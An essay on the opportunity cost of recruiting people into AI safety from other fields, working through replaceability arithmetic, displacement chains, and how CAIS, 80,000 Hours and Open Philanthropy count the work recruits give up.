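# The cost of drawing people into AI safety from other causes, universities and government

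## What is lost when someone is recruited into AI safety

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. The field is small but has grown fast. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that it had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Some of that growth came from field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding or connecting people to enlarge or strengthen a field. Most recruits were already doing something else, or were about to, and some of that work was useful. Its value is part of what is lost when they are recruited.

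Juliana Grant spent more than twenty years in applied public health, mostly in US federal, state and local government, and is now moving into AI safety. Grant describes the public health work as making decisions and designing interventions under great uncertainty, often on completely new problems and without enough information or money. When someone with that experience leaves, a health department presumably loses something, and how much depends on who takes over. Whether the move is worth it also depends on what AI safety gains that it would not have had anyway.

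Other careers are harder to divide into work before AI safety and work after it. Jan Brauner trained as a doctor and then took a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. The profile *Jan Brauner*, on the website of the Oxford research group OATML, lists widely cited work on which government measures slowed COVID-19 alongside papers on deception in language models. The years overlap, so it would be wrong to count all of Brauner's AI work as a loss to medicine. Patricia Paskov now evaluates frontier AI systems. According to RAND's profile *Patricia Paskov*, Paskov's earlier work included randomised trials with the World Bank and machine learning models for the magazine publisher Condé Nast. The losing field is the one a recruit leaves or would otherwise have entered, and it is not obvious from a CV whether that is development economics or magazine publishing.

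### The programmes and their funders

The lightest form of field-building is a course. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous pandemics and biological attacks). BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports over 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, so a participant's employer loses very little from the course itself. But BlueDot Impact also offers a Career Transition Grant to people who want to switch careers, and their employers may lose them entirely.

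Fellowships require a greater commitment, usually of some months, and offer training, contacts and often a mentor. MATS runs them for technical research, GovAI for governance and Tarbell for journalism. Fellows can come from very different careers. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, the list of people on a three-month policy fellowship, includes a diplomat with a decade in the British Foreign Office, a serving US Marine Corps pilot, a professor of public administration, a bioengineer, and the AI director of a humanitarian network who used to lead digital strategy at USAID, the American aid agency. It also includes people who already worked on AI policy in government, for whom the fellowship is hardly a change of field.

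University groups reach students before they have chosen a career, and advisers such as those at 80,000 Hours talk to people individually. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows of other kinds.

Philanthropy pays for much of this. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and one of its teams works only on what it calls capacity-building. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on that team, describes it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its remit is global catastrophic risks in general, but it now concentrates on AI. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation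 and many university groups. It also funds 80,000 Hours, which is relevant when weighing that organisation's recommendations of field-building.

### The basic calculation

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up, which here is mainly the work a recruit would otherwise have done. A counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme, grant or decision being evaluated. A person's replaceability is how closely the next available person would match their results in the same job.

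Start with the recruit's work in the safety post and call its value S. An enthusiast might stop there. But if the recruit had not applied, the employer might have hired someone else, and that person would have achieved something too; call it S'. The recruit adds only the difference, S − S'. The same reasoning applies to the post the recruit left. W is the value of the work given up and W' is what a replacement does there, so the losing field is worse off by W − W'. Put together:

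net gain = (S − S') − (W − W')

In an invented example, a recruit does 10 units of good in AI safety, where the next candidate would have done 6. The recruit would have done 3 units in their old job, where their replacement does 1. The net gain is (10 − 6) − (3 − 1) = 2. Counting only the recruit's work in AI safety would give 10, five times too much. Subtracting what the next candidate would have done, but ignoring the loss to the old field, would give 4, which is double the net gain.

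Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way, and can turn it negative:

| Assumption, all numbers invented | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | (10 − 6) − (3 − 1) | 2 |
| The safety post would have stayed empty | (10 − 0) − (3 − 1) | 8 |
| The next candidate was nearly as good | (10 − 9) − (3 − 1) | −1 |
| Nobody fills the old post | (10 − 6) − (3 − 0) | 1 |
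| The old field's work is worth three times as much | (10 − 6) − (9 − 3) | −2 |

The last row is the awkward one because subtracting W from S requires putting vaccination campaigns and AI research on a single scale, and the choice of scale may determine the result before anyone has looked at individual careers. Units exist for use within AI safety (the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, counts research years weighted for quality), but they don't measure the value of a year of public health work.

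S' looks more like a question of fact, but the evidence is mixed. 80,000 Hours holds that there is often a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates, and that organisations may struggle to fill a post at all, especially a senior one. That would make S' low. *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggests the opposite. It is based on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. One organisation had 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance. With that many plausible candidates, S' ought to be close to S.

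But the same interviewees said that posts stay open for months. Some employers seem to prefer leaving a post empty to risking the wrong hire, in which case S' can be near zero even with hundreds of applicants. A good CV also does not guarantee good work. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational records did surprisingly badly in work trials. I doubt that any one figure for S' would fit the whole field, and this sample is too small to provide one.

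A recruit who creates a new post has no rival candidate if nobody else would have done the work. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay by a civil servant, recommends creating work that nobody else would have thought of doing, and Grant is applying for seed funding for such a project. But the grant money could have gone to another applicant, and S' is then whatever that applicant would have done with it.

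### Resigning before there is a post

So far the recruit has stepped from one job straight into another. Suppose instead that the person resigns first and has a 40% chance of finding a safety post. The old field bears its loss of 2 for certain, while the gain of 4 arrives only four times in ten:

0.4 × 4 − 2 = −0.4

On these numbers, the move does harm on average, although it would do good if it succeeded. Resigning would do good on average only if the chance of success exceeded 50%. If the same person had kept the old job while applying, their old work would be lost only if the search succeeded, and the expected gain would be 0.4 × (4 − 2) = 0.8.

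Many people whose search fails would go back to their old field, so the calculation overstates the loss by treating them as never doing anything useful again. If the old field loses only 0.5 from a failed search instead of 2, the expected result is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and resigning becomes worthwhile. Whether someone should resign therefore depends heavily on how easily they can return. A health department may take back a doctor more readily than a university takes back a researcher who has stopped publishing.

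People do take this risk. At least three interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Others kept their jobs and put hundreds of hours into courses, applications and conferences. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a search for work on existential risk, with a focus on AI safety, that involved 27 applications in the first four months of 2025 and seven work tests. It also mentions 50 rejections. These accounts don't provide a success rate, and the 40% is still an invented figure, but it does not look absurdly pessimistic.

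A transition grant reduces the applicant's financial risk but does nothing for the employer they leave. The employer may even lose them sooner if the grant persuades them to resign early.

### The programme's share of the move

A programme can take credit only for moves it caused. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot, which had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles. If its courses had made each person in that second group a hypothetical 10% more likely to join the field, that would equal nearly 100 whole careers.

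The same fraction applies to the losses. If BlueDot caused 100 careers in AI safety, it also kept those 100 people from whatever they would have done otherwise. If the net gain is 2 units per move and BlueDot caused 10% of 1,000 moves, its total is 0.1 × 1,000 × 2 = 200 units. Counting S alone would give 1,000. The share shrinks the total but cannot change its sign, so if the average move does harm, a programme that caused a tenth of the moves did a tenth of the harm.

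Programmes often affect when someone moves into AI safety more than whether they move. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship had been very important, but that he would probably have entered the field regardless. The programmes made him useful much sooner. If, again with invented figures, a programme brings a twenty-year safety career forward by two years, it causes two years of safety work and two years of absence from the old job. If the value is spread evenly over the career, that is about a tenth of the total gain to safety and a tenth of the total loss to the old job.

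### Displacement chains

The candidate who loses the safety post to the recruit works elsewhere, and may displace another person there. A series of such moves is called a displacement chain. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* illustrates it with software developers. A good developer joins Charity A, which frees the runner-up to join Charity B. Charity B's second choice then joins Charity C in place of someone who isn't really qualified. Each developer may be only slightly better than the next, but all three charities are still better off.

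In the running example, suppose the runner-up for the safety post takes a biosecurity job and does 5 units of good, where the next-best candidate would have done 3. That candidate then takes a global health job that would have stayed empty, and does 1 unit of good. The gains now total 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

Filling the public health worker's old post also starts a chain, but this one reduces the net gain. The replacement has probably left another health job. If that person contributed 0.8 there and their successor contributes 0.3, the loss grows from 2 to 2.5. Simple replaceability reasoning, which 80,000 Hours retreated from in 2015, counts only the first replacement, so it misses both chains. With them included, the net gain is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5.

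That total weights every field equally, which few of the people concerned would do. Someone who cares mainly about AI safety, and counts all other work at a tenth of its value, gets 4 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.25 = 4.05. Someone who cares mainly about health, and counts AI safety and biosecurity at a tenth, gets 0.4 + 0.2 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.9. They disagree about whether the recruitment was good even though they agree about every move and every result.

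People further along a chain of job moves are less likely to share the first person's priorities, so the value of their work should be discounted, though not necessarily to zero. If a tenth of the people in a community put the same cause first, roughly a tenth of the value at the far end should still count, and more if the others care about that cause a little. It makes sense for someone with unusual priorities to prefer jobs where the benefit comes at the first step, especially jobs that would otherwise stay empty. It can even make sense to let a rival candidate have a job if they would otherwise work on something one thinks unimportant.

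A cause has to be given the same weight whether people are joining it or leaving it. A grantmaker who says that rejected safety applicants will do good in global health instead has to give equal weight to the health work that successful applicants left.

### Recruits' work, staff time and money

When people in AI safety discuss the opportunity cost of field-building, they often mean the time of those who run the programmes. Bergal argues that many recent hires at research and policy organisations could found or help to start field-building organisations, and would have more impact if they did. They would give up safety research or policy work, so the loss falls inside AI safety. The multiplier argument is also about how recruiters use their time. It is that spending a short time recruiting one equally able person for a whole career achieves more than spending that time on direct work. Bergal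 admits to having no rigorous method for comparing the two.

A commenter on Bergal's essay raised the separate matter of what the recruits themselves give up, asking why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, should work on AI safety. Another commenter replied that not everyone should, but pointed to two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on risks from AI. This example is good evidence that S can be high, but not evidence about W, because nobody in the exchange asked what had become of the doctors' old work.

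Money is the easiest of these losses to see. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* prices one six-month placement in a European policy organisation at €20,000. That sum could have funded another grant, but it does not measure what the fellow would otherwise have done in those six months. Whatever the placement's price, the fellow may have left very valuable work or been between jobs.

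A programme also spends staff time and money on people who would have moved into AI safety anyway, so this spending counts in full, while the net gain from recruits' work counts only for the moves the programme caused. Suppose it spends the equivalent of 0.3 units on each person who ends up in a safety post, and each move has a net gain of 2 units before that spending. If the programme caused half of the moves, its net gain per person is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it caused a tenth of them, the result is a net loss, 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

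## How funders and career programmes count the work given up

Field-building organisations and their funders have published several methods for judging whether a programme is worth its cost. Each method needs a value for W, the work a recruit gives up, and in most of them that value is zero or close to it. Occasionally someone chose that value deliberately. More often, they were measuring safety research, donations or staff time, and those units don't count the work done in a hospital or a ministry.

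### Research years at the Center for AI Safety

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a set of cost-effectiveness models for field-building, along with the code. One write-up, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, adds its assumptions one at a time, so it is easy to see where the calculation accounts for what a recruit would otherwise have done.

CAIS measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. It assumes that the scientist is at their most productive, does the work now, and chooses a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling an AI system with specially designed inputs. CAIS counts a professor's year as ten of a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's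 year as a tenth of one. It discounts research by 20% for each year it lies in the future, and further for the chance that the person will have left AI by then.

Over a period of 60 years, this gives:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

Here s is the weight for the type of job and a is the person's ability. The other terms can change over time: h is the amount of research labour, r is the topic's relevance to safety, p is the person's productivity compared with their peak, d is the discount for lateness and k is the probability that they are still in AI. CAIS calculates this with and without the programme and counts the difference. This accounts for what people would have done otherwise, but the formula gives no value to any alternative except AI research.

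CAIS starts with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and does research from year 2 to year 60. For simplicity, CAIS leaves out discounting, changes in productivity and the chance of leaving AI. The programme leads the students to work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, when they would otherwise work on topics to which CAIS gives a relevance of 0.

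With the programme: 0.02 × 58 × 1 = 1.16 QARYs each

Without the programme: 0.02 × 58 × 0 = 0 QARYs each

The ten students therefore add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 for every $1 million. The 2% appears in both lines. The programme doesn't make anyone more likely to become a scientist, so its whole benefit comes from changing what they study, and the result depends entirely on the zero. Other values are easy to try:

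| Relevance of the alternative research | QARYs each without the programme | QARYs the programme adds | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CAIS's assumption) | 0 | 11.6 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 5.8 | 29 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.32 | −11.6 | −58 |

The benefit halves if the students would otherwise have worked on something half as relevant, and disappears if their alternative was just as relevant. In the second case, the programme has spent $200,000 moving people between equally good topics.

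Zero may well be the right number for relevance to AI safety, since a student who would have trained neural networks to read mammograms would have added little to the field. But patients would have gained something from that work, so its total value isn't zero. Leaving that value out is misleading only if someone reads 58 QARYs per million as the programme's net value to the world. CAIS doesn't present the figure that way, and states that the models cover only benefits to technical safety research.

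The difference is clearest for people who come from outside AI. A future epidemiologist does no AI research and so contributes no QARYs. If a programme recruits that person, all their safety research counts as a gain, and if a safety researcher leaves to become an epidemiologist, all their remaining safety research counts as a loss. This is consistent, but it gives epidemiology zero weight in both cases. That weight follows from CAIS's choice of unit, not from an assessment of what epidemiologists do.

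CAIS acknowledged this limit for government, noting in its introduction to the models that they implicitly give no value to the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. It suggested a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods as one remedy, but didn't specify the rate.

Even with an agreed exchange rate, the programme's benefit depends on how well other people would fill the places the students give up. Suppose the ten undergraduates would otherwise have had the same 2% chance of becoming medical researchers, and that a year of medical research is worth half a QARY. If their places in medicine stayed empty, the programme would add 5.8 QARYs' worth of value, as in the table's row for 0.5, which is half of CAIS's figure of 11.6. If their replacements did 80% as well, medicine would lose only a fifth of the work, or 1.16 QARYs' worth across the ten students, and the programme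 would add about 10.4.

### Alternatives above zero

In its simple example, CAIS assigns zero value to the work participants would otherwise do. In its full models, it often assigns that work some value, because many participants already do research relevant to safety.

The clearest case is CAIS's model of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at a machine learning conference. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI system, and CAIS rates research on trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumes that the scientists, professors and PhD students who enter would have spent half their research on relevant trojans work anyway. It gives the other half a relevance of 0.1. Their average without the competition is therefore:

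0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

CAIS then assumes that taking part moves 2% of participants' later research towards trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. It credits the competition with the difference, 0.10. If CAIS had treated the alternative as worthless, it would have credited the competition with 5.15, about fifty times as much.

The student models also allow for differences in what participants would otherwise have done. They put MLSS, a summer course in machine learning safety that CAIS has since discontinued, at 19 QARYs per $1 million and undergraduate research stipends at 340. One reason for the gap was that CAIS thought the course changed participants' later research topics relatively little.

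CAIS also modelled paying a scientist to work on trojans for a year, at a cost of $500,000. Here it again counted the alternative work as zero. It assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs. Small reductions for time and productivity bring that to 84. If the scientist would otherwise have worked on adversarial robustness, the gain would be 10 × (10 − 1) = 90 before those reductions and about 76 after them, only a tenth less. Counting the old topic as 1 instead of 0 wiped out the entire benefit in the simple example, but it makes little difference when the new topic is far more relevant than the old one.

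### Where the numbers came from

CAIS wrote that it had taken most of its input assumptions second-hand, "following a short moment of thought", and had then adjusted them for consistency. It also warned that two plausible views of which topics are relevant could give results differing by a factor of a thousand. It published the parameters in a spreadsheet, with a "Tricky Concept Dictionary" for the most contentious ones.

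One reader asked how CAIS had estimated participants' abilities, such as 1.1 times the average for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students. The reader also asked which inputs were CAIS's own opinions and which came from evidence the programmes had gathered. Someone who had read the code found every ability parameter set to one, and asked where the tenfold ability of the scientist working on trojans came from.

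Another reader asked about the conference events, where the estimates of changed research topics looked especially important. CAIS replied that it had asked practitioners which topics they believed participants worked on before and after, and had then weighted the topics by its own view of their relevance. The reader answered that this still didn't explain why the practitioners believed it. The complaint is fair, because the estimate of what participants would have worked on without the event came from the impressions of people who knew the programme. CAIS said that in future it would rather survey participants before and after.

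It is unclear whether CAIS still uses the models. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked whether the results had changed CAIS's choice of programmes and whether it still relied on the approach, but no one has replied. It is safest to treat the models as a record of how CAIS reasoned in 2023.

Use of the unit did spread a little. AI Safety Camp, which runs short research projects for newcomers, commissioned an outside assessment that estimated 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000–30,000 each. Someone comparing this with CAIS's results assumed ten QARYs per new researcher and used the upper cost, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, close to CAIS's figure for undergraduate stipends. The assessment accounted for whether people would have entered AI safety anyway, but the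 conversion counts all ten years from each new researcher as gain, whatever they would have done instead.

### Plan changes at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours advises people in many fields, so it counted changes of plan rather than units of AI research. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, which covers the period up to December 2013, records a significant plan change when someone's stated probability of pursuing a particular mission, cause or next step has moved by at least 20 percentage points. The person must also attribute the move to 80,000 Hours, and there must be a plausible story about how it happened.

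In the review's example, a person who is 55% likely to go to medical school and 45% likely to go to law school moves to 75% and 25% after reading an article. This counts as one significant plan change, as would a move of the same size from medicine to law. The count doesn't subtract the value of the alternative career, because it assigns no value to either.

By the end of 2013, 80,000 Hours knew of 107 such changes. Most of the people involved had been heading for academia, corporate jobs without large donations, or conventional social careers such as teaching and non-profit work. Its survey suggested that the changes had made people much less likely to enter academia and much more likely to enter finance or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. 80,000 Hours therefore had some evidence, years ago, that academia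 was losing people.

By November 2016, 80,000 Hours had moved to counting "impact-adjusted" significant plan changes, which weight each change by how much it seems to matter, and had tracked just over 1,500 of them. The adjustment could include a deduction for the old career, but the total alone doesn't show whether it did. The 2016 review's valuation of the changes is based mostly on what people went on to do.

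The earlier review does contain one calculation that takes old careers seriously. 80,000 Hours assumed that people make a major career decision every four years. If each of the 107 had shifted by at least 20%, then it had redirected at least 85 years of work:

107 × 0.2 × 4 = 85.6

To achieve this, its team had spent 13 years of labour and £147,000, enough to pay for roughly another five years. These 18 years of effort had redirected about 85 years of work. The changes would therefore make up for the effort spent if they made the redirected work about 20% more valuable (18 ÷ 85 = 0.21).

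This calculation uses W as the standard of comparison. If a year in the old career is worth 1, a year in the new one has to be worth about 1.2. This is a far stricter test than counting everything after the change as gain, but it assumes that a year of the team's time was worth no more than a year of its users' old careers. If the team's time was worth twice as much, the cost rises to 31 years and the required improvement to 36%.

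80,000 Hours thought the improvement was likely because it judged its recommended careers to be several times as valuable as conventional ones. Someone who thinks highly of academic research or teaching has little reason to accept that judgement. In the review, 80,000 Hours itself listed the value of conventional careers as a key uncertainty and promised more research on it. It also made no allowance for replacements. Including them would have helped its case, since other people presumably took many of the corporate jobs.

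### Donations as the price of work

For its own staff, 80,000 Hours had a more concrete measure. It asked how much they would have donated if they had been earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to give much of the salary away. The answer for the period to the end of 2013 was £233,000, compared with £147,000 of actual spending. (The review gives the total as £370,000, but the two figures add up to £380,000.)

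The 2016 review used the same method. Staff, freelancers, interns and volunteers had put in about 28 person-years, and an earlier review had estimated that each member of the team would otherwise have donated about £18,000 a year:

28 × £18,000 = £504,000

80,000 Hours had spent about £700,000. It rounded the total cost up to £1.5 million, or £1,000 per plan change, because it regarded the forgone donations as a lower bound on the value of its staff's time. It also pointed out that most estimates in the effective altruism community left out such costs, even though they were often larger than the money spent.

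The organisation counted the work its own staff had given up, at a time when few others counted such work. For the people it advised, the 2016 review relied mainly on a single guess about people who earned to give.

80,000 Hours identified 20 of the largest donors among those who had changed plans, and 15 answered its questions. They attributed to its influence £675,723 of their past donations and just over £6 million of what they expected to give from 2017 to 2019. The total, £6.7 million, is about 4.5 times its costs. Some of these donors might otherwise have done useful work directly, and according to the review, the value of that work should be subtracted from the total. The review's guess was that this would reduce the total by no more than 50%. With the full 50% deducted, the donations are still about 2.2 times its costs. If only the donations already made are counted, the ratio is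 about 0.45 before the deduction and 0.23 after it.

The review gave three reasons for the limit of 50%. First, all the respondents believed they were doing more good by earning to give than they would have done otherwise. This is weak evidence, because people who have just changed career for moral reasons are unlikely to say that the old one was better. The second reason, which is more persuasive, is that many would have had a similar career anyway but given less, or given to less effective charities, so no direct work was lost. Third, one person had moved from software engineering to founding a company and was probably doing more good directly as well. But the review conceded that some could have become academics and might have achieved more that way.

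These reasons don't apply to most recruits to AI safety. The 50% figure is a guess about people who mostly kept their careers, such as bankers who started donating, or who would have had similar careers anyway. A public health official who becomes a safety researcher gives up their work in public health.

### What the 2016 review did with AI safety

The AI safety section of the same review describes 60 people 80,000 Hours had gathered who might become technical researchers, including 21 software engineers, six data scientists and three people finishing doctorates in relevant subjects. 80,000 Hours reported that people working on AI risk would trade $1 million a year in donations for one new safety researcher. It reasoned that if just one of the 60 became one, that would justify everything it had spent, but it subtracted nothing for what that person would otherwise have done.

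For many of the 21 software engineers, the omission hardly matters. An engineer who would otherwise have worked on an ordinary commercial product and donated £18,000 a year gives up very little compared with $1 million a year. The deduction could be much larger for a doctoral student whose own subject needed them, but it would have to be very large to reverse the result if one accepts the $1 million figure, which came from people in AI safety.

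Elsewhere the review does name what recruits would otherwise have done. One researcher at the Global Priorities Project, which advised governments on how to compare priorities, would have been studying philosophy. Another would have gone into theoretical physics, and a third had left pure mathematics. 80,000 Hours used these facts as evidence that it had caused the moves, but it didn't count the philosophy or physics given up as a loss. It may have thought the loss too small to count, but it didn't say so.

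The same thing happened with Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that collects donations from poker players. It had raised $1,146,683 in late 2014 and 2015, and 80,000 Hours deducted both its direct costs of about $127,000 and the $60,000 or so that its staff could have donated if they had earned to give:

1,146,683 − 127,000 − 60,000 = 959,683

One of the founders had been planning to earn to give in medicine. The method can therefore include the donations a doctor would have made, but not the benefit to the patients the doctor would have treated. Whether those patients lost much depends on who treated them instead.

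Forgone donations are a better measure for people whose jobs mainly produce money than for others. A civil servant on a modest salary could not have donated much, so by this measure they give up almost nothing by leaving, however good their work was. 80,000 Hours now marks the 2016 review as out of date, so it is evidence only of how the organisation reasoned at the time.

### Output per hour at Open Philanthropy

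A large funder has to choose between programmes that use very different mixtures of money and people. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) described how one team dealt with this. Claire Zabel led the team at the time, and it later became Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. It aimed to increase the number of people able to work on longtermist projects, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a priority.

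The team's giving had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021, and its work was now limited by a shortage of "aligned" people, meaning people who shared its priorities and could do the work, rather than by money. Zabel therefore preferred "time-effectiveness", as the post calls it, to cost-effectiveness. For its newer programmes of short-term support, the team began to put quality-weighted longtermist output per hour of its own time ahead of output per dollar.

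In a hypothetical comparison, an advice service costs $1 million, takes 2,000 hours of aligned people's time and produces ten safety researchers. A scholarship scheme also produces ten and costs $2 million, but takes only 400 hours because it mostly hands out money. The advice service produces twice as many researchers per dollar, but the scholarship scheme produces five times as many per hour of aligned people's time. Zabel drew much the same contrast between paying for 80,000 Hours' advisers and giving scholarships directly.

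This calculation counts as spent only the hours of grantmakers and grantees who already share the priorities. It doesn't deduct a newcomer's hours, because those are what the programme is trying to obtain. The comparison between advice and scholarships would therefore be the same whether all ten recruits had left a vaccine trial or had been unemployed. Zabel mentions that important projects will use a lot of labour with a high opportunity cost, but this refers to the labour of people already committed to the cause.

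Taken literally, the policy treats recruits differently depending on the field they leave. Moving an experienced biosecurity researcher into AI safety would use up scarce longtermist labour if that person already worked on preventing extinction, but recruiting someone from malaria research would use up none. Zabel doesn't draw this conclusion and may not have had such cases in mind.

The policy has a reasonable defence. Zabel called it a heuristic and said that ideally the team would have a trustworthy way to convert hours into dollars. It was for choosing between grants with the same purpose. If two programmes recruit similar people from similar places, subtracting the value of the recruits' old work from both won't usually change which is better. Leaving that value out matters when one programme recruits final-year students and the other senior officials, or when the funder is deciding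 how much recruitment to fund.

By 2022 the team was also spending less time evaluating grants. It had concluded that most of what it wanted to fund would be good enough, partly because many people working on longtermist priorities reported that its grantees had helped them get there. Its surveys in 2020 and 2023 asked about this. These reports are evidence of how much the programme contributed to people's moves. Someone can correctly credit a scholarship with leading them into AI safety without knowing, or being asked, what their old field lost.

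### How the same funder counts health

Open Philanthropy has published more of its arithmetic for global health and farm animal welfare. Its *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives four simplified examples based on real grants, under pseudonyms. None concerns AI safety or values a career that somebody gave up, but they show the kinds of alternative that its staff are used to subtracting.

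In one, a fundraising group with expenses of about $300,000 had raised about $800,000 for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities mainly in global health. A survey suggested that 15% of the money came from donors who had already come across effective giving elsewhere. The grantmakers took that share off:

$800,000 × 0.85 ÷ $300,000 = 2.27

Each dollar spent therefore raised $2.27, above their threshold of 2. The calculation deducts 15% for money donors would have given anyway, the same kind of deduction used to work out a programme's share of a career move. It counts the other 85% in full. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to a local hospice, but this simplified version doesn't subtract the hospice's loss. A programme's share of a career move similarly leaves out the work the recruit gave up.

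The other examples contain deductions too. For a trial of a cheap tuberculosis drug, the grantmakers assumed that researchers would have developed the treatment eventually, and credited the grant only with making it available a year sooner. When they valued better testing for lead in paint, they gave 10% of the credit to the development of the test and the rest to regulators and campaigners. The grantmakers carefully estimated what would have happened without the grant, but they did not count what the trial's doctors or the lead-paint researchers would have worked on instead.

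This part of Open Philanthropy also has a common scale, which CAIS only suggested. Its unit is the value of giving $1 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. On that scale, it values a year of healthy life at $100,000 and looks for grants that produce around 2,000 times what they cost. Nobody has published a version for people leaving health work for AI safety, but a rough one isn't hard to construct.

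Suppose a health official's departure costs ten years of healthy life, after allowing for whoever takes over. That is a loss of $1 million on Open Philanthropy's scale. Suppose also that a $50,000 grant paid for the move, and that the funder holds it to the same standard as a health grant. It would then have to do $100 million worth of good:

$50,000 × 2,000 = $100 million

The loss is 1% of that, so it would change the decision only if the grant was very close to the standard. The official's departure would have to cause the loss of 1,000 years of healthy life to cancel out a grant that only just met the standard. Some people in public health may well have that much effect, for instance if they run a national vaccination programme that would falter without them, but most people in the field probably don't.

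This makes the omission look small, but it assumes that the AI safety work really does $100 million worth of good, which many people would dispute. The 2,000-fold standard applies to global health grants, where staff can at least count deaths and illnesses. For AI safety, someone would first have to put a value on a slightly lower risk of catastrophe, and a small change in that value could easily be much larger than the $1 million on the other side.

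### What funders keep to themselves

This section describes published methods, and funders don't publish everything. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked the public claims of 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and the Talos Fellowship. None had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. The programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had asked their own participants.

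Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, counts a placement as growth for the field only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. In the basic calculation, the first condition concerns the programme's share of the move and the second concerns S − S'. Thomas-Walters thinks the programmes measure far too little, but doesn't ask them to measure what their alumni left behind. GiveWell, by contrast, asks whether a health programme diverts workers from other useful tasks.

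In the discussion that followed, a commenter from MATS said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but had never shared them, and expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Those investigations may well have looked at what fellows would otherwise have done. Another commenter wished that Coefficient Giving would publish its rough calculations for grants of $10 million or more, which would settle whether it counts the work people give up. Until then, the omission of that work from its public documents is only weak evidence that its grantmakers ignore it.

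Funders sometimes see impact assessments that the public has not. After reading Thomas-Walters's audit, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, published an assessment that it said it had already used in a funding application. But unpublished assessments aren't always thorough. According to Thomas-Walters, Kairos had recently raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective", which covered around 80 people.

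Coefficient Giving's comments about applicants suggest that it has no fixed requirement. Thomas-Walters quotes its retrospective on a call for proposals from careers organisations, in which staff reported that applicants tracked their results in many different ways. The staff were considering a project to set clearer standards. If they go ahead, they could add a standard question about participants' previous work with almost no effort.

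Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* follows more than 600 former fellows but leaves open how many would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. It reports that several fellowship leaders badly want this figure, so they have clearly considered that part of the counterfactual. But the figure would not cover the value of what the rest would have done instead of AI safety.

The commenter from MATS argued that MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at an established safety organisation, so the best applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option. This is a sensible argument about fellows choosing between MATS and other work in AI safety, which are the alternatives the commenter listed, but it is much weaker for someone leaving a health department. That person's decision shows that they preferred the fellowship, perhaps because they thought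 it more important. The department had no say in the decision and may have disagreed.

The amount of a small grant to an individual, like the price of a Talos placement, shows the funder's cost and not the value of the recipient's old work. The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp used the grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, to estimate that a year of retraining in AI safety costs $53,000. The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. In 2026 EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and will support field-building as well as technical safety and governance.

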